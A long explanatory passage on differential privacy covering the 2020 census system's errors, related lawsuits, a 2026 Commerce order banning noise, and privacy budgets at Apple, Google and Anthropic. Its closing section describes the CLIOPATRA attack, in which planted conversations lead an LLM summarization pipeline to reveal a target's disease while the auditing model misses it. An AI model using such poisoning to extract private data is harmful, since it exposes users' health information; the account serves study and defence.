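At a workshop in December 2019, users showed that the demonstration data were much less accurate for areas outside the Bureau's main hierarchy of states, counties, tracts and blocks. About 40% of incorporated places cross tract boundaries, and almost 40% of American Indian reservations cross county boundaries. The algorithm had no noisy count for such an area as a whole, so the area's total was the sum of many parts, each with its own error. If an area consists of 25 parts with independent errors of equal size, the error in its total is five times the error in one part.

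According to the National Academies, the Bureau had not fully recognized this problem before the workshop. Noise accumulated because of the geography, so the Bureau could reduce it by changing the geography. It added the separate branch for tribal areas and redrew the algorithm's block groups to follow town boundaries more closely. With the final settings, the average error was 3.55 people for incorporated places. For places with fewer than 250 residents, Abowd and Hawes report an average error of 1.5 people.

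This fixed most of the error in total population, but not in all the details. At another workshop in June 2022, users still listed American Indians and Alaska Natives among the groups with less accurate age and household data.

Even small errors in a town's population count can cost it money. Tennessee shares sales tax revenue among its towns by population, at about $115 a person. The National Academies estimate that about 5% of places with up to 500 residents have errors of 5% or more, and that some Tennessee towns could gain or lose $2,000 to $3,000. That dollar range assumes each town has 500 residents. In a town of 60, a 5% error is three people, or about $345, which fits better with the small errors that Abowd and Hawes report.

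### People without homes

The strangest errors were in the data for individual blocks. Some blocks were listed with residents but only vacant homes, and others with occupied homes but no residents. Sometimes there were fewer people than households.

Suppose a block has one house with three residents. The Bureau publishes the number of houses exactly, but adds noise to the number of people and to whether the house is occupied. The published tables can then place three people on a block whose only house is vacant. The algorithm could not detect this contradiction because it processed people and housing separately throughout. To set the noise, the Bureau needed a fixed limit on how much one household could change the counts, but it had none because households vary in size. Swapping had avoided the problem by moving whole households.

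The noise created these contradictions, and post-processing failed to remove them. In 2020 a committee of state demographers who work with the Bureau asked it to fix the "illogical and implausible values" before choosing the final settings. They proposed three rules:

- The number of occupied homes on a block should be exact.
- People in households should appear only on blocks with occupied homes.
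- Each occupied home should have at least one resident.

The Bureau did not adopt them, and the contradictions remained in the redistricting data of August 2021. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks and warned them not to calculate household size from the data. At least two companies now sell versions of the data with the anomalies smoothed out.

Combining blocks did not help every data user. The Northern Virginia Regional Commission builds 1,415 small zones from blocks to plan roads, schools and fire stations. It judged the household sizes unfit for use in the 503 zones with fewer than 450 people. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2023), the record of the June 2022 workshop, notes that household sizes from the redistricting data tended to be too low.

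The Bureau changed its method and provided better figures in May 2023. It attached each household's size to the record of the person who heads the household before adding noise, so the two could no longer contradict each other. But it published most of the more complex tables linking people to their households only for the nation and the states, although it had planned to publish some of them for much smaller areas.

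### What the Bureau offered users

In July 2018, the Bureau published an official notice asking, for the first time, how people used its data. The answers could have shown which figures needed the most accuracy. But Bouk and boyd point out in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the Bureau did not mention in the notice that it was planning a new way of producing the data. It warned only that it might publish less detail. Respondents struggled with a spreadsheet whose purpose they did not understand, and many used it to defend tables they feared losing.

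The demonstration data worked much better because users could now point to a particular county or town and say what had gone wrong. From March 2020 the Bureau also published measures of the average error. Users' comments led to the larger budgets, the new geography and the switch to Gaussian noise. But the comment periods were short, and small organizations often lacked the staff to respond in time.

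The error measures gave the average error for counties or towns, but no margin of error for a particular figure. Vink, who represents New York in the Bureau's program with state demographers, used them to score each variable 1 if its average percentage error was below 10% and 0 otherwise. Vink found that the August 2022 data were much better than the October 2019 data, but that age distributions in small areas were still a problem.

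The Bureau also published the algorithm's code and settings, which answered the objection that outsiders could not examine the system. This did little to help a county planner who wanted to know whether a figure was reliable. The National Academies found that most users could not interpret the code or how the privacy budget was divided.

In 2021 Kenny and colleagues also asked the Bureau to release the noisy counts from before post-processing. The Bureau at first refused, but after a lawsuit it published these noisy measurement files for the 2010 demonstration data in April 2023 and for the 2020 census that June. It had already deleted the files behind the August 2021 demonstration data, so it ran the algorithm again to produce the 2010 files.

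### What the noisy files revealed

The files allowed researchers to estimate errors in race counts without seeing the confidential records. Let T be the true census count for an area, N the noisy count and P the published one. Then

P − N = (P − T) − (N − T).

The last term is only noise, which averages out over thousands of areas, so the average of P − N estimates the average bias in the published data. Total population is easier to check, because swapping never changed it and the 2010 publication gives T.

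Kenny and colleagues used both methods in their 2023 evaluation. The table compares the average error in a block's total population with two sources of error present in any census.

| Source of error | Average error per block |
|---|---|
| People missed or wrongly included | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as data entry or a wrong location | 1.5 |
| Swapping, 2010 | 0 |
| Noisy counts before post-processing | 39.1 |
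| Published counts from the TopDown Algorithm | 4.9 |

Post-processing, which users had blamed for bias, also removed most of the noise. Without it, the counts would have been useless for many blocks, because the median populated block has 23 residents. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the counts before post-processing are too noisy to replace the published data, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people.

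Post-processing left errors that repeat from one run to the next. The Bureau had run the algorithm twice on the 2010 data with fresh noise, so Kenny and colleagues could compare the errors. The errors in the two runs were unrelated for the total population of tracts, which get their own noisy counts, but for voting districts their correlation was 0.60. If each run adds new noise to the same fixed error, the correlation equals the fixed error's share of the variance, which would be 60% here. Kenny and colleagues square the correlation instead, and put that share at about 40% in the worst case. By either calculation, a user who knows only the size of the noise can't work out a reliable margin of error for a voting district.

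For race and ethnicity, the new system's errors were about as large as those from swapping. Under either system, a block's count of one racial group was typically off by about three people. Users had worked with race data of this quality for years without knowing it. Swapping had added no error to total population counts, but Kenny and colleagues roughly estimated that the new system increased the variance of the total error in block populations by about 75%.

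The undercount matters more in larger areas. Errors from missing people do not cancel out, and they grow with the population. This kind of error averages 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents and 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. Privacy errors stay about the same size. In one comparison, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* puts the effect of privacy errors at four people in either direction, while other errors could add as many as 230.

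Those other errors also varied by group. The Census Project's *National Academies Report Critical of 2020 Census* (2023) summarizes the finding that net undercounts grew substantially for Black and Hispanic people and for American Indians on reservations, while White and Asian people had larger net overcounts than in 2010. Correcting the undercount would improve accuracy for a city or state far more than removing the noise would, though the noise can be the larger problem for a small group on a few blocks.

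### Why the two sides talked past each other

If the new errors in race data were no worse than the old ones, something else must explain the anger. In *Differential Perspectives*, an essay first published in 2022, boyd and Sarathy (2026) trace it to different ideas of what a census count is. They drew on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews with people involved in the dispute.

The Bureau's privacy specialists had been altering data for 30 years. They saw a published count as an estimate with many sources of error, and differential privacy as a better way to manage one of them. They expected users to welcome the openness. But many users had treated census figures as an exact headcount. These users could hardly believe the Bureau intended to change the data, and seemed not to know it had done so since 1990.

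The law encouraged this belief, since the Supreme Court has required states to justify population differences between congressional districts even when they are smaller than the census's own expected error. boyd and Sarathy call the shared picture of neutral, objective census data a "statistical imaginary". When the Bureau described its noise, it also exposed the limits of every earlier census, and many people lost trust in the data and the agency. boyd and Sarathy doubt that better software or clearer explanations alone can restore that trust.

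Abowd and Hawes concede part of this. They write that the Bureau had done a poor job of telling users about the noise in earlier censuses. Users also lacked the information to compare privacy noise with other errors.

boyd and Sarathy extended their criticism to the accuracy studies, as Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance*, acknowledge in their reply. The studies had used the published 2010 data as a benchmark, although those data were themselves altered. That is a fair objection to comparisons of race and age. It does not apply to total population, for which the 2010 tables matched the Bureau's own records exactly. Users who complained about altered block totals had noticed a real change, and no view of statistics makes sense of three people living in a vacant house. The essay explains the users' shock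 better than it explains their specific complaints.

### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies criticized how the Bureau adopted differential privacy but took no position on whether the method is good in general. Major changes to the census usually follow years of trials. The Bureau tested the mail-in census for decades, for example, before using it widely in 1970. But it chose the new privacy system late in the planning for 2020, without a backup plan or a prior test on a census, and kept going when serious problems appeared.

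This delayed the data and left users with fewer tables. The main file on age, households and housing came out in the summer of 2011 for the 2010 census, but not until May 2023 for the 2020 census. The 2020 file had 36 tables for blocks, down from 73. The panel accepted that publishing fewer tables can protect privacy, but objected that the Bureau had made most of the cuts without consulting users.

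The panel also found the explanations inadequate. Users needed something like a confidence interval for each figure and a plain measure of how much the risk of disclosure had grown as epsilon rose, but they had neither. The panel thought it unclear whether privacy budgets as large as the final ones gave people much protection.

One of its examples is data that would have helped users judge the census itself. Among households that did not respond on their own, the Bureau published the percentages in each tract that it had counted by interviewing a household member, by asking someone else such as a neighbor, or by using government records. The three percentages should add up to roughly 100, but the Bureau had added so much noise, at an epsilon of 3, that the sums varied widely. The panel found it hard to imagine an attack that would exploit these figures, and thought the Bureau had given no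 convincing reason for obscuring them.

For the 2030 census, the National Academies recommend that the Bureau treat disclosure risk as a matter of degree and protect sensitive items more than harmless ones. The Bureau should start early, involve users throughout, and have a tested plan by 2027 or 2028. The National Academies also want research on measures of risk and accuracy that people can understand, and on practical ways for users to account for noise. They favor legal penalties for people who deliberately disclose confidential information, so that protection does not depend on noise alone.

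The most concrete recommendation is to publish the exact population of every state, county, town, school district and tribal area, however small. This would settle the complaints about town budgets and restore the exact totals that swapping had preserved for those areas. It would also weaken privacy. Abowd and Hawes warn that exact block totals give an attacker a huge advantage, because every reconstruction then has the right number of people in each place. The panel did not ask for exact block totals, and the warning matters little for a town of 2,000. But for a village or reservation with a few dozen residents, an exact total would help an attacker nearly as much as an exact block count.

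## The lawsuits and the 2026 order banning noise

Opponents of the Bureau's noise sued twice, and both suits failed on procedural grounds. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, then banned noise in June 2026.

### Alabama's suit

The state of Alabama, Representative Robert Aderholt and two Alabama voters sued the Commerce Department on March 10, 2021, five months before the redistricting data came out. Federal law entitles states to "tabulations of population" for drawing districts, which the plaintiffs took to mean figures unaltered by any unlawful statistical method. They predicted that skewed data would dilute the voters' votes and cost their communities federal money, and they accused the Census Bureau of skipping the required procedures for such decisions. They called the size of epsilon "immaterial" because they considered differential privacy unlawful at any setting.

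The Bureau replied that Title 13 required it to protect people's answers, and that differential privacy was the most efficient way to do so while keeping the data useful. It also argued that the plaintiffs were guessing about data nobody had seen. On June 9 it told the court about its larger final privacy-loss budget.

On June 29, 2021, three judges in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama ruled for the Bureau in *Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce*. They found that the state had no right to sue. A 1997 law lets "any person aggrieved" challenge a statistical method used in the census, and it lists residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress, but not states.

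Aderholt and the two voters did qualify under that law, but they could not show an injury before the data existed. Their own expert had found that small populations tended to grow in the demonstration data, so the noise might have increased a rural voter's influence. The complaint about procedure was more concrete, but it failed because the plaintiffs waited 42 months after the Bureau's first announcement, and 27 months after its formal plan, to ask for an emergency order.

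The judges thought the voters might well return to court once they had the final figures. Alabama's attorney general told NPR (2021) that the state would study the August data before deciding its next step. On September 9, four weeks after the release, the court let the plaintiffs drop the case, according to the American Redistricting Project. The larger final budget may have persuaded the plaintiffs that the data were good enough, although they had argued that the method was unlawful at any epsilon.

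### The Florida suit

The second suit came in September 2025 from the legal group America First Legal. Stephen Miller, who helped found the group, is now one of President Trump's senior White House aides. The plaintiffs were two Republican youth organizations in Florida and their leaders, and Representative Byron Donalds joined them in November. All About Redistricting's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a history of the case, lists differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates of missing residents in group quarters as the suit's targets. The plaintiffs wanted new census results, but the noise could not have lost Florida a House seat because the Bureau had published state totals without noise.

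In February 2026 the court dismissed the suit as too late. The plaintiffs had four years to sue, and the court decided that this period began no later than August 12, 2021, when the Bureau released the redistricting data. They filed about five weeks after the deadline.

Two weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new complaint that left out the noise and challenged imputation, the statistical method the Bureau uses to fill in people at addresses where it could get no answer. In 2020 the Bureau added 10.9 million people this way, or 3.4% of the count. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the new complaint in July in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026). It found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy, and that they were still too late.

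One judge dissented, warning of "a legal and temporal trap". The plaintiffs' lawyers, Mills, Percival and Crossin (2026), build their appeal to the Supreme Court on that warning in their *Jurisdictional Statement*. They argue that a claim isn't ripe until the evidence arrives, and that by then the elections have already taken place. This describes the difficulty of challenging state totals fairly well. It is less convincing for the noise in the redistricting data, since Alabama's voters could have gone back to court with the final figures and chose not to.

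The Trump administration has opposed the suit throughout. In *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department asked the trial court to reject the new complaint, and on October 14 the government asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) lists the case for the justices' conference of November 13, 2026. The appeal concerns only standing and the time limit, so the Court would not examine the noise even if it ruled for the plaintiffs. Neither court decided whether differential privacy was lawful or whether the Bureau was right to use as much noise as it did.

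### What the order bans

The Commerce Department issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, on June 4, 2026. The order applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. These agencies use "disclosure avoidance" to mean any method that keeps published figures from revealing individuals, and the order sorts these methods into three categories.

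| Category | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | Preferred |
| Suppression | Withholding particular values | Last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat the figures' accuracy or usefulness |
| Noise infusion | Adding random values to some entries in a dataset | Banned |

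The order leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the Bureau must protect people as well as it did before, but with fewer tools. Suppose it wants to publish a table for a village with 30 White residents, 9 Black residents and 1 Asian resident. If the total of 40 is public, withholding only the last figure doesn't help, because anyone can find it by subtraction. The Bureau must also withhold the count of Black residents or combine the two small groups into one of 10. Either way, readers lose that count to protect one Asian resident. With noise, the Bureau could have published all three counts with small errors.

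The ban goes well beyond differential privacy. The U.S. Census Bureau also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion in its August post, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. Although swapping doesn't add random numbers, Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, argued at a statistics conference on August 2 that it changes the values of confidential records and that researchers have classed it as noise for about 20 years. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that without swapping, protection moves back toward the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

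The order still allows some randomness. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, an account of the August session, that the Bureau may use synthetic data to fill gaps in responses, though not as the final protection for a published product. Outside the 2030 census, it may also use probabilistic rounding if an internal committee approves each product. This method might round a count of 7 down to 5 with probability 0.6 and up to 10 with probability 0.4, so the average result is still 7. The rounded count contains random error, much as a noisy count does, so whether the ban covers a method depends partly on what the method is called.

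### The officials' reasons

The order commits the Department to "accurate and objective information" but contains no explanation of what was wrong with noise. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer later said that "indiscriminate" noise, even where no law required it, had "undermined confidence in the department's products and cast doubt on their integrity". According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Eichamer did not respond when a reporter asked for examples.

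According to Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, Bureau officials have since added that advanced methods are hard to explain and therefore erode trust. They also argue, reasonably, that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression and allow for them. A reader who sees a population rounded to the nearest 10 knows that the original count is within 5 of it, but the Bureau never gave a margin of error for individual figures in the 2020 redistricting data.

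The claim about accuracy is weaker. Rounding to the nearest 10 produces an average error of about 2.5 people, compared with 1.75 for county populations under the 2020 system in the Bureau's own test. Rounding to the nearest 5 would reduce the average error to 1.2, but it would hide less. The Department has set no rounding unit, so nobody can yet tell whether the new figures will be more accurate than the old. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

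### The critics' replies

Five organizations of researchers and data users issued a joint response, the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). They expect the order to result in less privacy, less usable data, or both, and want the Department to rescind it. If it won't, they ask it to publish a plan and invite comments before changing any products.

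Critics also object to the lack of consultation. The order took effect immediately, without public comment. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, says that, as far as the center knows, no department has overruled its statistical agencies in this way before. According to Quinterno, the Department regards the ban as a policy choice that it can make internally. The Bureau writes that it gave technical guidance. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the Department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

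Privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a tool cannot make the conflict between privacy and usefulness any easier to resolve, so future releases will be either much less useful or very unsafe. This prediction may be too stark for large populations, which the Bureau can describe in some detail without exposing anyone, but it fits small ones better. Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, said the redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable.

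### What the Bureau expects to lose

The Bureau concedes that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and small groups. "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable," said Michael Hawes, who chaired the August session and had defended the 2020 system in print with Abowd.

Accounts of that session differ on how much data will disappear. Hart, who attended, reports a clear assurance that the Bureau would not discontinue any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relies on attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire data sets. Both accounts could be true if the Bureau continues a survey but stops publishing some of its tables.

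Small places have the most to lose. Quinterno notes that 59% of North Carolina's towns and cities have 2,500 or fewer residents. According to the Association of Public Data Users, 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and even county figures may be hard to publish there. Officials who need more detail could apply to use confidential data in a secure research facility, but few rural governments have the staff for that.

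The Bureau plans to change its products one at a time:

| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027, decisions in 2028 |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Employment data from state records | Noise continues until states revise the agreements that require it |

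Data already published will stay as they are. The order's first visible effect was to delay figures from the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households every year about income, housing and other subjects. The one-year figures normally come out in September, but in August 2026 the Bureau postponed the 2025 figures indefinitely while it worked out whether they complied with the order. Quinterno expected the five-year figures, which cover every community and usually appear in December, to be late as well.

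The National Academies had asked for a tested plan for the 2030 census by 2027 or 2028. The Bureau now plans to show users the first results in 2027, using a method it has yet to design. A new administration could revoke the order in 2029, but that would leave little more than a year before the count.

### Would a better explanation have prevented the ban?

The officials' reasons suggest that the Bureau lost the argument over noise because it explained the noise badly. The National Academies independently found the Bureau's explanations inadequate, and boyd and Sarathy described how users lost trust when they learned that census counts had never been exact. Desfontaines thinks the 2020 system angered people partly because it made errors impossible to ignore.

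Hart identifies a different failure, which is that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a decision about how much risk to accept. Hawes now says much the same about the balance between accuracy and confidentiality: "It is a policy decision." Because the Bureau had treated the choice as technical, it was poorly placed to object when political appointees claimed the decision as theirs.

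But the people who had received the poor explanations generally did not want the ban. The Association of Public Data Users reports that even critics of the 2020 noise are deeply concerned about the order. The ban also covers swapping, which did little damage to public confidence because few users knew about it. If the Department's main concern had been that users didn't understand or trust the noise, it could have asked them what they wanted instead.

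The first evidence that the decision was political is how the Department made it. The Bureau was already running a research program for 2030. Its working group had compiled ten ways to protect block populations, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping, synthetic data and noise, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. The order ruled out at least five of them by category, regardless of their merits.

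Noise also had political opponents. Talking Points Memo reports that groups associated with Miller and with Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had long campaigned against the Bureau's methods. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) notes that the order came amid other efforts to change what the government publishes about race, ethnicity and citizenship. *Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census* (Wang, 2026) reports a proposal to drop questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, on the grounds that the answers are less needed. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) reports other proposals to add a citizenship question and reclassify noncitizens as nonresidents. Public comments on the changes closed on October 13. The Association of Public Data Users says that officials have used the noise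 order to justify removing some of the demographic questions.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. Bureau officials deny any political aim, and none of the documents made public shows one. The Bureau chose differential privacy during Trump's first term, and the administration has spent 2026 opposing America First Legal's lawsuit instead of settling it. The order could also have come from a sincere belief that official figures should not contain deliberate errors.

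Even so, the political reading explains more of the facts, at least if "political" means that appointees imposed their own priorities without testing them against expert or public opinion. Clearer explanations to data users would probably not have stopped them. The Department issued the ban without consulting its many well-informed opponents. The Bureau's poor explanations did, however, give the Department a plausible public reason for the ban.

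## Companies that set their own budgets: Apple, Google and Anthropic

Technology companies choose their privacy-loss budgets without comment periods or demonstration data. Apple kept its first budget secret, and outside researchers worked it out from the company's software. Google has published budgets for several language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system for summarizing its users' conversations that has no formal budget.

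### Apple's daily allowance

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to study which emojis people use, which new words they type, which links they follow into apps, and how they use search suggestions. Each device would add noise to its own data before sending anything, much as in randomized response. This "local" form was meant to keep the data private even from Apple. The company did not say how much noise the devices would add.

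Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the Mac software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. They read its configuration files, changed the settings and watched what the computer prepared to send. For emojis and new words, the noise matched the settings, with an epsilon of 1 or 2 per item, but a device could send many items.

| Data | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Epsilon per day |
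|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search suggestions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs did not yet use the links feature, so their real limit was 6 a day. The limit on iPhones was 14, because their settings allowed only one new word a day.

The allowance renewed every day, any unused part rolled over, and there was no lifetime limit. Since pure epsilons add, the settings permitted a total epsilon of 16 × 365 = 5,840 in a year. The total was 2,190 for a Mac and 5,110 for an iPhone, and an epsilon in the thousands provides no meaningful privacy guarantee.

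To see why daily renewal matters, suppose a phone answers the same yes-or-no question every day with ε = 1. Each answer is true with probability 0.73, so a single answer reveals little. After a month, the more common answer is the true one more than 99% of the time. After a year, about 267 of the 365 answers will be true, which makes the true answer practically certain.

An observer could do this only if they knew that all the answers came from the same phone. Apple attached no identifiers to the reports, which it periodically deleted from its servers. These precautions are sensible, but users have to trust Apple to take them, and local differential privacy was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

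Apple responded to the study by saying that its data collection was purely opt-in, according to Wired. That is a weak answer, because the consent screen did not mention epsilon. iPhone in Canada's *Apple's 'Differential Privacy' Still Collects Too Much Specific Data* reports that Apple also disputed how far it could link the data to a particular person, and said it varied the noise by type of data.

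9to5Mac quotes Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as saying, "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee." Google claimed an epsilon of 2 in most cases for a system similar to Apple's in its Chrome browser, with a lifetime ceiling of 8 or 9. Google had also published related code, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*.

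Apple later described its algorithms, and the tradeoffs between accuracy, privacy and computation, in *Learning with Privacy at Scale*. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that the company sets an epsilon for each "donation", meaning one submission from a device, and strictly limits the number of donations. The limit slows the loss of privacy, but the total loss still grows for as long as a person keeps donating. Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* reports that researchers at Imperial College London later showed that an attacker could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data collected this way.

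In 2025 Apple described how it uses differential privacy for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. For Genmoji, a feature that draws a custom emoji from a written description, Apple checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on randomly chosen devices. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a phrase only when hundreds of people have used it.

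A rough calculation shows how a threshold of that size can arise. Suppose 100,000 devices answer truthfully half the time and otherwise pick yes or no at random. Even if nobody has used the phrase, about 25,000 devices will say yes, with a standard deviation of about 137. Each real user adds half a yes on average, so a phrase needs about 800 users to raise the count by three standard deviations.

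Emails are too long for this approach. Apple instead has a language model write artificial emails on many topics and turns each into a list of numbers that captures its subject, language and length. It sends these lists to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports which artificial email is closest, with noise added to the report. Apple learns which topics are common without the real emails leaving the device.

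As with the earlier system, only people who opt in take part. In the 2025 post, Apple gives the size of the crowd, "hundreds of people", but no epsilon. The crowd size is much easier to understand than an epsilon, but users can't work out from it how much their own repeated answers could reveal.

### Google's keyboard models and VaultGemma

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word using models that Google trains on what people type. The phones do part of the training and send back only the resulting changes to the model. In a 2023 paper, Zheng Xu and colleagues at Google reported that they had trained more than twenty such models with differential privacy, and that every future neural language model for the keyboard would need a differential privacy guarantee.

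The privacy unit is everything one device contributes to training. Xu and colleagues report budgets with rho between 0.2 and 2. These convert to epsilons between about 4.5 and 15.6 using the Census Bureau's formula and delta.

Google used a much smaller unit for VaultGemma, an openly released language model with one billion parameters. It trained the model on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code and scientific articles. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion.

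At each training step, the software calculates how every sequence in a batch would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size to limit the effect of one sequence, then combines the changes and adds Gaussian noise. Sampling adds further protection because each batch contains only about 518,000 of the dataset's roughly 13 billion sequences, so a given sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch.

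This protects a detail well if it appears in only one sequence. If someone's phone number appears once in one forum post, the model will be almost the same as if Google had never collected that post. An attacker who tests whether the post was in the training data, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will detect it at most 7.4% of the time.

The guarantee weakens quickly for information that appears in more than one sequence. If it appears in k sequences, epsilon becomes kε, and delta grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

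| Sequences containing the detail | Epsilon | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0000000001 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | More than 1 (no guarantee) |

Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate unit. A person whose phone number is on 50 websites therefore has no formal protection for it, because the model may learn the number as it would any other widely repeated fact. The same is true of a blogger's habits and opinions if they appear in hundreds of posts.

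In practice the noise may protect repeated text better than this bound suggests. Google's team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it would produce the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages. But this test only detects copying, and a model could still reveal a phone number in a new sentence.

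The noise also made the model less capable. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy noise | GPT-2 1.5B, an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likely end of a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team compares VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in the factual accuracy of the models' text. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma used the training data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

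### Three tiers of epsilon

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to training models with differential privacy, proposes three tiers for the budget.

| Epsilon | Protection | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong | The definition itself |
| Up to 10 | Reasonable for many uses | Common practice |
| Above 10 | Weak or none | Needs other evidence, such as tests with simulated attacks |

The first tier has a clear mathematical justification. At ε = 1, one person's data can change the odds of any output by a factor of at most 2.7. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee if the definition is taken literally. The guide acknowledges that the limit of 10 is a widely used but undocumented goal. Developers adopted it largely because stricter budgets often ruin large models, so it reflects what is achievable more than how much privacy loss people should accept.

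The tiers also assume that the privacy unit is a person, or that each person contributes only one example. VaultGemma doesn't meet this condition, so its epsilon of 2 isn't enough to put it in the second tier. The keyboard models come closer to meeting it because their unit is a device. Some belong in the second tier, and others, with epsilons above 10, belong in the third.

### Clio's protection without a budget

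Anthropic wanted to know what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system it built, which has four layers of protection:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to omit private information.
2. The system groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
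3. A model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain it.

Tamkin and colleagues thought formal guarantees were hard to apply to such detailed descriptions, so they relied on tests. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group description contained private information. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* cites this kind of testing as evidence that Clio's outputs contain "no identifiable private information".

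The audit did not include anyone trying to break the system. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attacker who knows a few facts about a person and plants conversations in the system. The attacker designs these conversations to be grouped with the person's and to make the model reveal private details when it describes the group.

Researchers attacked a local copy of Clio using 100 artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of conversations when Qwen models ran the system, with almost no wrong answers. When Anthropic's own models ran it, the attack revealed the disease in 17% of conversations, with no wrong answers.

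The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. Among 100,000 conversations, it worked on 2% of targets with Anthropic's models, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. But in a separate test, the auditing models that make up the fourth layer flagged none of 163 descriptions that had given away a disease.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, commented on the attack's feasibility, and listed improvements it was considering. In 2026 it also let outside researchers design studies for Clio to run. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only the summaries, which Anthropic published in August. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights.

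Before the release, Anthropic gave the summaries to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified none, but they linked one group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) includes the audit's threat model and a plan to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

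The threat model describes planted conversations as possible but impractical, because Anthropic reveals a study's dates only afterward, samples randomly from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review every description. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher involved in a study, or someone the researcher knows, could know enough about its design to plant conversations, and that the audit did not test this.

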